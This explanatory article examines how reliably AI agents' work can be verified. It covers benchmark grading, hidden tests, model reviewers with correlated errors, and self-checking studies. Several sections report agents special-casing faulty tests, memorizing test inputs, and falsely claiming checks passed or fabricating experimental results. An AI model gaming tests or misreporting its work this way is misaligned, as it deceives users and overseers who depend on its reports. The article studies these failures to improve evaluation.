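A change that fails any blocker scores zero, and one that clears them all scores up to 100% depending on its quality. An average of 45.5% therefore means that at least 45.5% of attempts, and perhaps quite a few more, cleared every blocker, so these scores are not the share of changes a maintainer would merge.

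FrontierCode measures something closer to what a software company wants, but outsiders largely have to trust Cognition about its quality. Cognition doesn't plan to release the tasks, because published tasks can end up in training data. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* labels the earlier version "Not enough info". Cognition's launch announcement also gives one of its main figures two meanings. It advertises an "81% lower false positive rate" than SWE-Bench Pro, then applies the same 81% to all grading errors, including rejections of correct code.

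*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would include audit results, checks for leaked answers, the hidden requirements that tests assume, and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. Publishing the hidden requirements could give away private tasks, but Cognition could publish the other three without releasing any tasks.

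### Agents that satisfy the test without doing the task

An agent that can see the tests may write code that passes them and does little else. To measure this, Ghosh used programming tasks whose visible tests contradict the written requirement, so no correct solution can pass. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed about a fifth of these tasks, and two other Claude models passed under 3%. Every passing solution treated the faulty test as a special case.

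Such contradictions also occur in real benchmarks, where OpenAI's audit found tasks whose tests don't match their descriptions. Ghosh reduced Sonnet's unearned passes on 60 of the tasks from 22 to between 1 and 8 by adding a single sentence to its instructions, such as a notice that a person would review the work. Sonnet's success on ordinary tasks didn't measurably change.

*SpecBench* (2026) tests agents on longer projects that can be solved honestly. The visible tests check each feature separately, and the hidden tests combine the features. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones, and the gap was larger for smaller models. One "compiler" was a 2,900-line table of memorized test inputs. In the refund shop, an agent's program might handle gift cards and partial returns correctly in separate tests, then fail when a customer returns part of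 an order bought with a gift card. Honest mistakes can also cause such failures, so the gap overstates the amount of deliberate gaming, though the customer is affected the same way in either case.

Hiding all the tests creates a different problem. In *Building to the Test* (2026), agents asked to write a software library, which is code for other programs to use, built too little of it when they had no access to the tests. Agents with access put the tested behavior into a throwaway demonstration program and left the library unused or missing.

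*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) examined passes on five agent benchmarks and found that, among models released before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, the share obtained by breaking the rules generally rose with each release. These rates depend partly on the loopholes in each benchmark, so they are not a measure of a model's character.

The 3/*n* bound also fails if the agent games the tests. The bound holds only if the tested inputs are a fair sample, and a program written to fit the tests will work on those inputs even if it fails on others. A vendor should therefore keep some tests hidden from the agent and report those results separately.

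### When the agent reports its own tests

Someone other than the agent determined the results in these experiments. But a customer often has only the agent's closing statement that it ran the tests and they passed.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports that coding agents wrote about their work in real programming sessions with records of what the agents had done. It found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports.

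Most of these claims are about work the agent really did. In a separate collection of 339 claims that agents withdrew or corrected after a user objected, 69% overstated what the work had achieved, about 6% misreported the result of a check, and 4% misreported which actions the agent had taken. In one case, an agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had sent the finished code to the wrong place. In another, it reported that a repaired service was "deployed and healthy", although the health check was for an older version and the repair wasn't running yet. The tests and the health check were real, but neither supported the claim. Invented tests may be more common than the 4% suggests, because users can object only to what they notice.

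*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) compares four coding agents. The two whose actions the author could trace had run the tests before their final message in all 288 steps. Yet across the four agents, the author confirmed 13 cases in which an agent claimed more in its final message than its work supported. One agent reported that its own single test passed, but its code failed all three hidden tests.

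Research agents seem to invent more. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) gives an example in which an agent reported a "robustness check" on 44 items from two historical texts, but the code it ran contains no such check. A model grading the report gave it full marks without comparing it with the code. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites an earlier study in which coding agents produced fabricated or invalid experimental results in about 80% of the cases inspected.

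The tianpan.co blog post *The Verification Step Your Agent Pretended to Perform* suggests asking who wrote the words "verified X". If the model wrote them, they don't establish that a check took place, because a model can write them either way. The post goes too far in suggesting that agents that report on their own checks often skip nearly all of them, since the two agents with 288 out of 288 did not. But a customer can't tell from the final message whether an agent did its checks.

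### What turns a report into a test result

A program outside the agent's control has to run the tests and write the log. In Ghosh's main experiments, the host computer copies the agent's files after the agent stops, runs the tests on the copy, and keeps a signed record of every tool call. The agent can still misreport the result, but anyone can check its report against the log.

The log must also identify exactly what was tested. For code, this can be a cryptographic fingerprint of the files, which would have shown that the "healthy" service was the old version. For an agent, the log must identify the model version, the instructions and the tools, because a change to any of them can alter the agent's behavior.

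Finally, the tests need a known-bad case, something definitely wrong that they should fail. Otherwise, a test that passes everything will produce a perfect log. FrontierCode applies this to tests that agents write by running them on the original, buggy code. If they pass there, they don't detect the bug. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* describes a similar rule in ProgramBench, a benchmark in which agents recreate existing programs. Each test must pass on the real program and fail on a dummy.

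But a dummy is an easy case, and a test that catches it may still miss a subtle error. The refund shop should take its working payment program, remove only the "only once" rule, and confirm that the tests now fail, then do the same for each of the other two rules. It also needs a known-good case written differently from the original, to catch tests that are too strict. FrontierCode's task authors write one for each task. A second correct solution with a different function name would have shown that the get_annotation test was too strict before any model attempted the task.

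## Experiments on review by a different model

Tests work well when a program can decide whether the result is right, but no program can reliably decide whether a customer who said "fine, whatever, just do it" consented to a refund. A shop might therefore ask a second AI model to read the conversation. How much this helps depends on how well the second model spots errors and how often it makes the same mistakes as the first.

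### What the reviewer sees and returns

A reviewing model is usually an ordinary language model with a special prompt. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) used a prompt that suits almost any subject. It tells the model that it is a teacher evaluating a student's answer, then gives it the question and the answer. The model must consider whether the answer is accurate, is soundly reasoned and fully addresses the question, then explain its analysis and finish with "correct" or "incorrect". The researchers know the right answers, so they can count false acceptances and false rejections.

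In other experiments, the reviewer lists faults, and researchers compare its list with the errors they planted. Or it scores two attempts at the same task, and researchers count how often it prefers the better one. A comparison supports a weaker claim than a pass, because the reviewer will prefer one attempt even if both are wrong, as when an agent proposes two refunds and both go to the wrong card.

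The reviewer also needs the right evidence, which the model judge in the LeanGuard experiment sometimes lacked. A reviewer that sees only the agent's closing message can judge whether the message is plausible. But it needs the order record to check the payment method, and the refund history to check the "only once" condition.

### The arithmetic of shared errors

Suppose two reviewers each miss a share *m* of wrong refunds. Let *ρ* be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they miss refunds independently and 1 if they miss exactly the same ones. The share that gets past both is

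**m² + ρm(1 − m)**

The first term is the chance that two independent reviewers both miss a refund. The second is the covariance, the extra chance that comes from their tendency to miss the same refunds. If each reviewer misses 20%:

| Correlation *ρ* | Share of wrong refunds both miss | Out of 1,000 wrong refunds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 40 |
| 0.25 | 8% | 80 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 120 |
| 0.75 | 16% | 160 |
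| 1 | 20% | 200 |

With a correlation of 0.5, three times as many wrong refunds get through as a buyer would expect from two independent reviewers.

Adding reviewers soon stops helping much. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) analyzes a model of several AI agents attempting the same step, and the mathematics also applies to reviewers. In the paper's simplest example, a shared cause makes some failures happen together, so the chance that every agent fails never drops below *ρm*. With the numbers above, three reviewers would all miss 10.4% of wrong refunds, and a hundred would still all miss 10%.

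A product with a single reviewer has a similar problem, because the reviewer's mistakes may overlap with the agent's. Both might mistake sarcasm for consent, for example. Anchan and Sen suggest that a reviewer that normally catches a share *q* of errors catches only *q*(1 − *ρ*), where *ρ* measures its dependence on the agent. A reviewer that normally catches 80% would catch 40% at *ρ* = 0.5. They have not tested this formula on real reviewers, but a reviewer surely catches fewer errors the more it depends on the agent.

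In the 1970s, long before language models, computer scientists proposed having separate teams write the same program and comparing the outputs, on the theory that different teams would make different mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in 1986 with 27 independently written versions of one program. Over a million test inputs, the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

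### How often different models make the same mistake

Language models from different companies also often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33%. On a second set of questions, most of which had ten options, 349 models were tested, and two models that were both wrong chose the same answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

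Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even across companies. A buyer who replaces a weak reviewer with a strong one may therefore get fewer errors, but the remaining errors may overlap more with those of the model being reviewed.

Models from different companies can also make the same mistakes. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

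The researchers then used one model's answers as the answer key for grading the others. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the judge, especially those from the judge's own company, because a wrong answer counted as right whenever the judge made the same mistake. A reviewer that reads an answer and its reasoning might do better. Multiple-choice questions also leave few ways to be wrong, so the 60% figure is not an estimate for agents' work in general.

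Two later measurements suggest that the problem persists. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families pairs of sentences and asked whether one followed from the other, contradicted it, or did neither. The right answer was whichever label most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that would carry the same information:

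**9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2**

The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% expected from nine independent judges with the same individual abilities. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item on average. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time.

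People also disagree about many of these sentences, and Kohli counts a defensible minority reading as an error. That could inflate the correlation, although item difficulty explained only about 7% of the panel's shortfall. A panel may still be useful to a buyer who doesn't know which judge is best, since the average judge scored about 67.5%.

The second measurement comes from *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026), which reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the others often outvoted it.

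*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) notes that when models consistently make the same mistakes, there is no contradiction to detect, so accuracy estimates based on agreement fail. The refund shop would need to test its agent and reviewer on conversations with known right answers to find out how often they are both wrong.

### Reviewers from the same family and from other families

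Lu and colleagues asked whether a model is better at checking its own answers, those of related models, or those of unrelated ones. They list 37 open-weight models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The main comparisons use the 21 that were further trained in following instructions or reasoning. The other 16 are base models without that training.

The nine benchmarks cover school and competition mathematics, commonsense questions, science and social science, Sudoku, logic puzzles, and matrix multiplication. To measure what checking adds, the researchers use

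**verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are right − solver's accuracy**

The solver is the model that produced the answers. In the earlier refund example, 80% of the agent's decisions were right before any check. A checker that accepts 70% of wrong decisions has a verifier gain of about 4 percentage points, while one that accepts 5% has a gain of about 19. A vendor that published its checker's verifier gain would show how much the checker contributes.

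The gain also predicts how much results improve when the solver keeps trying until the checker accepts an answer. Lu and colleagues tested this with 144 solver-checker pairs, allowing up to ten attempts per question, and the predicted gains closely tracked the real ones.

Gains were largest when the checker and solver came from different model families, smaller when they came from the same family, and smallest when a model checked its own answers. The difference comes largely from how often checkers accepted wrong answers. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and other models in their family, but slightly fewer from other families. Among 108 pairs of models from different families, the checker accepted more wrong answers when its own solutions resembled the solver's.

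Some models may gain little from a second check of their own answers because they already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the answers from Qwen3, a family of reasoning models, but in only 1–2% of those from the older Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.

Gains were also larger for mathematics and logic problems, where checking is often easier than solving, than for questions that depend on factual knowledge. A model can't check an answer about a fact it hasn't learned. In the refund shop, recognizing consent is probably closer to answering a factual question, because the reviewer needs the same ability to interpret the customer's words as the agent.

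Some of the advantage of cross-family checking may come from easier errors rather than from independence. When a strong model checks its own work, the only mistakes to find are a strong model's, which are few and hard to spot. When it checks other families, some of the work comes from much weaker models, which leaves more room for improvement.

Some of the cross-family pairs are related, because the four "DeepSeek" models are versions of Qwen that DeepSeek retrained, as their full names indicate. Separating the families properly might have made the advantage larger.

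The result that similar models accept more of each other's mistakes is still good evidence for choosing a reviewer from another model family. How much this would help with 2026's leading agents is much less certain, because the models tested are far weaker and answered single questions instead of carrying out long tasks.

### A different reviewer or a better one

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested newer models on work closer to what an agent does. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 artifacts in Korean: ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. It then planted five errors in each, 150 in total, such as false facts, contradictions and missing functions.

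Claude reviewed the artifacts itself, sometimes in a fresh context. GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash also reviewed them. The full experiment had 900 review sessions. Each reviewer returned a list of faults, and a program matched the list against the planted errors by line number and keywords.

These are the main results for reviewers that saw only the artifact, with Claude working in a fresh context:

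| Reviews | Planted errors found, of 150 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One by Claude | 56 | 37.3% |
| One by GPT-5.4 | 64 | 42.7% |
| Two by Claude | 64 | 42.7% |
| One by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 | 85 | 56.7% |
| One each by Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87 | 58.0% |

For the same number of reviews, the mixed pair found 21 more errors than the two Claude reviews. This is the best direct evidence for using a different model, and a statistical test suggests the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But a single review by GPT-5.4 found as many errors as two by Claude, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer on this test.

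Separating the two explanations requires comparing the mixed pair with two reviews by GPT-5.4. On the 29 artifacts where all the sessions worked, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76. That difference could easily be due to chance, so the experiment cannot show whether the buyer should pay for a different model or just a better one.

The two models also tended to miss the same errors. Claude missed 94 of the planted errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86. If their misses had been independent, they would have both missed about 54. They both missed 65, which implies a correlation of about 0.3 and left 43% of the planted errors undetected.

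Song is unusually open about the study's problems. The study has a single author. The records of Claude's reviews are transcriptions without the raw output, so nobody can check them against what the model wrote. Song excluded one run because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had created the record files. GPT-5.4 worked in a coding tool that could read files, and Song doesn't know which folder was open. None of GPT-5.4's findings mentions the answer key, but the model could still have had access to it.

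The scoring may also have favored GPT-5.4. The matching program looked for Korean keywords, but 20 of the 30 Claude reviews in the main comparison were in English. The main comparison used Claude's best run, and its other two runs found only 37 and 29 errors. Mixed pairs from all the runs found 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors, and pairs of Claude reviews found 30.0% to 42.7%.

Song also tried the comparison on public data from an older experiment, in which two models looked for errors in their own answers and a third, Claude 3 Opus, reviewed the same answers. Replacing one of two same-model reviews with a review by another model changed the share of errors found by 0.5 percentage points, indistinguishable from zero. This is a weak test because the models are older and the tasks are different, but its result does not support the larger gain.

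The best reviewer depended on the type of work. On a score that penalizes both missed errors and unfounded complaints, Claude did slightly better than GPT-5.4 on code (40.7% against 37.2%), while GPT-5.4 did much better on tutorials (42.1% against 24.5%). Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheapest reviewer, did no better overall than Claude rereading its own work in the original conversation, so using a different model did not make up for using a weaker one.

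All the reviewers also listed many faults, only about 30% of which matched a planted error. Some of the rest may have been real errors that nobody planted, but a developer would still have to read them all.

Planting errors lets researchers count how many a reviewer misses. In a company's everyday code changes, nobody knows the number of faults, and developers can count only the comments they found useful. A reviewer can therefore earn a good reputation while missing most of the serious faults. To estimate the reviewer's false acceptance rate in real use, a company would have to track which approved changes later needed repair, or have experienced maintainers examine a sample of them. METR's maintainers did a similar check on code that had passed its tests, and would have rejected roughly half of it.

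### Choosing among several attempts

Model reviewers do better when the task is to choose the best of several attempts. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case for model reviewers. An agent often succeeds on one attempt and fails on the next, so a reviewer that can tell the two apart improves the final result without any change to the agent.

Kwok and colleagues show the reviewer two attempts at a task, including the agent's actions and their results. The reviewer scores each attempt on a 20-point scale. A language model assigns a probability to every possible score before it produces one, and most systems keep only the most likely score. Kwok and colleagues instead average all the scores, weighted by their probabilities. If the model puts 60% on a score of 18 and 40% on a score of 13, the result is 16. They repeat this several times and ask separately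 whether the attempt meets the requirements, whether its output is right, and whether its records contain signs of failure. They then use a tournament to pick the winner.

In one example, an agent had to speed up a database query without changing its results. Both attempts produced a faster query, but only the successful one compared the new query's results with the original's on the real database. A reviewer using an ordinary five-point scale gave the two attempts the same score in 88 of 100 trials and preferred the successful one in the other 12. With the new method, the reviewer preferred the successful attempt in 77 trials and the unsuccessful one in 23.

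Whether this is an improvement depends on the use. For choosing between attempts, 77 correct picks is much better than the roughly 56 expected from breaking the 88 ties with a coin. But on the ordinary scale the reviewer never preferred the wrong attempt, and the user can at least see from a tie that the reviewer couldn't separate the two.

With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the reviewer, the method improved results on both coding benchmarks:

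| Benchmark | Average single attempt | Attempt the reviewer chose | Perfect choice every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench V2, five attempts by GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified, one attempt each by three models | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% |

On MedAgentBench, a set of tasks using simulated health records, the success rate rose from 70.2% to 73.3%. Kwok and colleagues write that the method recovers a large part of the possible improvement. It recovered a little over a third of the possible improvement on one coding benchmark and a quarter on the other.

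These are real gains, and on Terminal-Bench the reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was an older, cheaper model than the agent it reviewed. The same model did poorly in Song's experiment. It probably did better here because choosing between two attempts is easier than finding every error in one. Kwok and colleagues' reviewer could also see the results of the agent's commands, such as error messages, whereas Song's reviewers had only the finished artifact.

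Repeating the review helped a little. When the reviewer compared a successful attempt with a failed one on Terminal-Bench, it scored the successful one higher 74.7% of the time with one evaluation and 77.5% with 16. Repetition averages out random variation, but a reviewer that misunderstands a task tends to make the same mistake every time.

The tournament always picks a winner, even when all five attempts have failed, so the chosen attempt has not passed a check, despite the method's name. On Terminal-Bench, 13.5% of the winners were wrong. An accurate label would be "best of five attempts, as chosen by a model". To call the result verified, a vendor would also need to set a minimum score for acceptance and measure how many wrong attempts score above it.

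### Judging work without an answer key

Every experiment described so far had an answer key. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested models on proposals for AI safety research, where the quality of an idea is a matter of expert judgment.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher, with high confidence, scored one at least two points above the other. Other researchers' scores favored the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose that proposal 60% of the time, and the others ranged down to about 41%. Guessing would give 50%. With so few pairs, each figure is uncertain by about 10 percentage points, so even the best result is only narrowly better than guessing.

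Part of the problem was that models responded to features unrelated to quality. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs of proposals prompted by the same question.

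In the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, a reader objected that neither the researchers nor the models had a fair chance, because the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and the models reasoned briefly and could not search the web. Fable 5's results give the objection some support, since it scored 48% at its lowest effort setting and 60% at its highest. But Baig and colleagues found that only Fable 5 improved with more effort both when comparing two proposals and when scoring them one at a time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, then among the best models on general tests of agents, scored near chance.

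Before discussing the proposals, the researchers had preferences that matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time, without any selection for confidence. A vendor that offers to verify research proposals would therefore first have to specify whose judgment its reviewer is meant to match.

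## Experiments on models judging their own answers

A vendor can avoid paying for a second model by asking the first one to check its own work. The argument for this is that recognizing a right answer is often easier than finding one. Whether self-checking helps a language model depends heavily on the task.

### When checking is easier than solving

In the puzzle Game of 24, a player combines four numbers with ordinary arithmetic to make 24. Finding the solution 6 ÷ (1 − 3/4) for 1, 3, 4 and 6 can take several minutes. Checking it takes seconds, because 1 − 3/4 is 1/4, and 6 divided by 1/4 is 24.

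The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes two kinds of task where a model can get this advantage without outside help. In the first, the answer splits into parts that are easy to check separately. For example, a model that has listed politicians born in New York can check each name in turn. In the second, a simple rule determines whether the answer is correct, as when a sentence has to contain five given words. Many real tasks fit neither description. For example, to check whether a customer consented, the refund agent has to interpret the same words again.

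Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) make the same point about medical images in *Verification Mirage*. A model can check the solution to an equation by substituting it back in, but to check whether a scan shows a fracture, it has to look for the fracture again, this time with an answer already supplied.

### Early gains and where they came from

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) had a model write an answer, criticize it, and rewrite it using the criticism, for up to four rounds. Scores on seven tasks rose by about 20 percentage points on average. Many of the largest gains were on matters of taste, such as making a conversational reply more engaging. On school mathematics the gain was at most 0.2 points. ChatGPT said everything looked good for 94% of the math answers, although only about 75% of them were right. When an outside source told the model which answers were wrong, the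 gain rose to more than 5 points, so the model could repair some errors that it could not detect.

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) gave the model a memory. After a failed attempt, the model writes a note about what went wrong and reads it before trying again. This requires a way to tell that an attempt failed. In a text game about household chores, a fixed rule checked for repeated or excessive actions, and the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks. In programming, the model ran tests it had written itself, which produced the 91% score that Kong and colleagues cite. But on HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, the model retried only the questions it had gotten wrong, which a grader identified by comparing each attempt with the right answer. A customer who needed the model would not have those answers to check against.

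Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, measured how much this help mattered. They ran up to two rounds of correction, first stopping as soon as the answer was right, then leaving the model to decide for itself whether to change its answer:

| Model and test | First answer right | After correction, stopping when right | After two rounds without that help |
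|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, commonsense questions | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, commonsense questions | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

The commonsense questions have five options each. If GPT-3.5 had made two random guesses among the remaining options whenever it was wrong, its score would have risen from 75.8% to about 88%. The 89.7% in the table is therefore very weak evidence that the model can find its own mistakes.

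Without the help, GPT-3.5 changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. Asking the model to look for problems may itself have led it to change its answer.

Huang and colleagues also found that some of Self-Refine's gain came from a poor first prompt. In one task, the model had to write a sentence using up to 30 given concepts, and self-correction had raised its score from 44% to 67%. When they put fuller instructions in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8% on its first attempt, and self-correction then lowered the score to 75.1%.

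*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) uses problems that a short program can check exactly. One is graph coloring, in which the solver assigns colors to points so that no two linked points share a color. Checking a solution means going through the links one by one, so this should be an ideal task for self-critique.

GPT-4 judged the colorings poorly. It rejected 113 of the 118 correct ones and accepted 25 of the 382 wrong ones. Its criticisms cited many links that did not exist. Only 5 of the 30 colorings it accepted (17%) were correct, compared with 24% of all the colorings it judged, so a buyer would have done slightly better by ignoring its verdicts. When GPT-4 revised its colorings using its own criticism, its success rate fell from 16% to 2%.

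Self-critique did help in Blocksworld, a set of puzzles about stacking blocks, where success rose from 40% to 55%. Feedback from an exact checking program, which reported only whether each plan was correct, raised it to 60%. Stechly and colleagues then gave GPT-4 no feedback and had it attempt each problem up to 15 times until the program accepted an answer. This worked about as well as giving it the program's feedback, so most of the benefit came from several attempts and a reliable checker.

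Kamoi and colleagues reviewed the literature up to May 2024 and found no major study in which a model, under fair conditions, corrected its own answers on general tasks using only its own feedback. They concluded that models could usually correct their errors when given reliable feedback, but had trouble producing that feedback themselves.

### The Verification Mirage study

These early studies mostly measured whether answers improved. Jin and colleagues measured the checker's errors, which matter more for a "verified" label. They tested six small open-weight vision-language models (about 4 to 8 billion parameters), which take images and text, on five sets of questions about medical images.

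A model answered a question about a scan. The same model then received the scan, the question and the answer in a fresh context, and judged whether the answer was correct. A separate program using a language model compared each answer with the reference answer. A human expert agreed with the program's result in 98 of 100 sampled cases.

On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers, with rates from 46% for Phi-4-Multimodal to 92% for HuatuoGPT-Vision. Judging from the published averages, they also accepted about 81% of their right answers, so acceptance is only weak evidence that an answer is right. If a refund agent made the right decision 80% of the time and a checker with these rates reviewed its decisions, about 82% of the accepted decisions would be right.

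To test whether the models were lenient toward all wrong answers or especially toward their own, Jin and colleagues had each model judge the wrong answers of all six, without saying which model had written them. Their analysis of the 122,364 judgments adjusted for differences in how lenient the models were and how convincing their errors were. All six models still had higher odds of accepting a wrong answer when they had written it themselves, by a factor of 2.3 to 8.5.

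Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so these factors do not apply directly to percentages. If a model accepts half of other models' errors, a factor of 2.3 means it accepts about 70% of its own, and a factor of 8.5 means about 90%.

The models favored their own right answers as well as their own wrong ones, so part of the effect is a general preference for their own answers. In a smaller test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the preference was on average about 7 percentage points stronger for wrong answers, mainly because of three of the six models.

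### Why a second look repeated the error

A fresh context alone seldom fixes a model's wrong answer. Seeing the proposed answer could bias the model, so Jin and colleagues hid it and had the model solve the problem again. In 79.0% of cases where the first answer was wrong, the new answer repeated the error or was compatible with it. In a stricter follow-up on 1,503 wrong answers, solving again gave the right answer in only 8.3% of cases.

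Another explanation is that the models rely too little on the image. When Jin and colleagues substituted a similar scan, the models still accepted 66.4% of the wrong answers they had accepted before, and 70.4% of the right ones. The replacement may sometimes have shown the same condition, so this doesn't prove the models ignored the image. But marking the relevant part of the scan didn't reliably help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

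Some of the models' approvals also contradicted each other. Phi-4-Multimodal accepted both answers in 63 of the 68 cases where the two candidates were "yes" and "no". A vendor can run this test without knowing the right answer, by asking the checker about a refund decision and then about the opposite decision. If the checker approves both, its approvals are not evidence that either decision is right.

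A wrong approval can also make an error persist when an agent uses the approval as feedback. Jin and colleagues ran a five-round loop in which the model answered, checked its answer, and tried again using the verdict and explanation. Depending on the dataset, 66.9% to 96.0% of initially wrong answers ended up wrong but accepted by the model, and only 1.5% to 5.9% ended up right. Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6% over the five rounds.

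### The proposed repair

The repair, called MirageCheck, replaces the general question "Is this answer correct?" with a narrow question about what the image shows. It applies only to answers the model has already accepted.

Suppose the model has answered that a chest scan shows pneumonia. In a new session, it answers the original question again without seeing that answer, and this time says that the lung has collapsed. Three steps follow:

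1. **Contrast:** The model sees both answers but not the scan, and writes a neutral question that would distinguish them, such as whether the windpipe has shifted to one side.
2. **Measure:** In another session, the model sees the scan and this question but neither answer, and records what it observes.
3. **Bind:** The model sees the recorded observation and the two answers in random order, without knowing which came first, and picks the one that the observation supports.

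The original answer stays accepted only if the model picks it in the last step. The rival answer only helps identify what to look for and doesn't count as a vote against the original.

MirageCheck lowered false acceptance considerably, but the paper gives inconsistent figures for the reduction. The false acceptance rate is 39.5% when averaged by dataset and 44.8% when averaged by model. The two should be equal, since they cover the same 30 combinations of model and dataset. The improvement over the best competing method is 19.4 or 14.6 percentage points, depending on which set of results is right.

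The repair also rejects more correct answers. On PMC-VQA, one of the five datasets, false acceptance fell from 72.5% to 40.3%, but false rejection rose from 14.8% to 31.4%. If an agent is right 80% of the time, these changes would raise the share of accepted answers that are correct from about 82% to 87%. When the researchers instead withdrew the same number of acceptances at random, the checker became slightly worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones, so the gain doesn't come only from accepting fewer answers.

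MirageCheck used about nine model requests per answer on the two datasets where the researchers counted them. In a comparison on two datasets, it accepted 55.8% of wrong answers, while a majority vote of nine ordinary self-checks accepted 76.0%.

In the five-round loop, MirageCheck kept average accuracy at 41.3%, almost exactly where it started, while ordinary self-checking lowered it. Holding accuracy steady without improving it may be enough for a "verified" label, which only has to identify right answers. But a false acceptance rate of around 40% is still far too high for a shop sending out money.

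### Picking from its own attempts

A model can also use its judgment to choose among several of its own answers. In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, presented at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, Jain tested this on 86 problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers. The model attempted each problem eight times and then selected one of its solutions.

GPT-5.4-mini made eight attempts at each of 86 problems. It produced at least one correct solution on 47 of them (54.7%) but picked a correct one on only 36 (41.9%). On 11 problems, it chose a wrong answer even though it had produced a correct one. All eight attempts were wrong on the remaining 39.

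Jain reports that the model's judgment still recovered 36% of the possible improvement over a single attempt. This implies that a typical single attempt was right about 35% of the time and that selection added about 7 percentage points. Gemini-3.5-flash recovered 43% of its possible improvement.

The stronger of the two models had a larger gap between producing a right answer and picking it, and Jain concludes that the gap grows with capability. Two models are too few to establish a trend. Both are smaller, cheaper models, although the paper calls them frontier models.

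Jain also tested outside checkers. Compared with self-selection, a stronger model from another family improved selection by 3.5 percentage points, and a weaker one worsened it by 2.3 points. With only 86 problems, these differences amount to three and two problems, so either could be chance. The direction is plausible, though, since using a different model did not make up for using a weaker one in Song's experiment either.

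### How far the results apply to stronger models

The 71.0% figure is not a reliable estimate for leading models, because the models in the Mirage study were small and answered fewer than half of the questions correctly in the correction loop. Medical images are also unusually hard to check. In a separate comparison of five models, false acceptance was 22 to 34 percentage points higher on medical images than on general ones.

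The best direct measurement on large models comes from *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (September 2026), by Luo, Wei and colleagues. They gave ten models 89 tasks to complete by typing commands into a computer, and ran each task three times. For each run, they found the point at which the agent first had a complete solution, recreated the computer's state at that point, and ran the benchmark's official tests on it. They then compared the results with those of the agent's own next checks.

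| Model | First solutions that were right | Wrong first solutions that its checks exposed | First solutions that were right when its checks found no error | Final solutions that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 69.8% | 29.8% | 26.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.8% | 53.8% | 62.8% | 78.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 57.8% | 67.3% | 77.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.2% | 49.6% | 64.2% | 78.7% |
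| Average of all ten | 31.9% | 61.4% | 51.5% | 57.3% |

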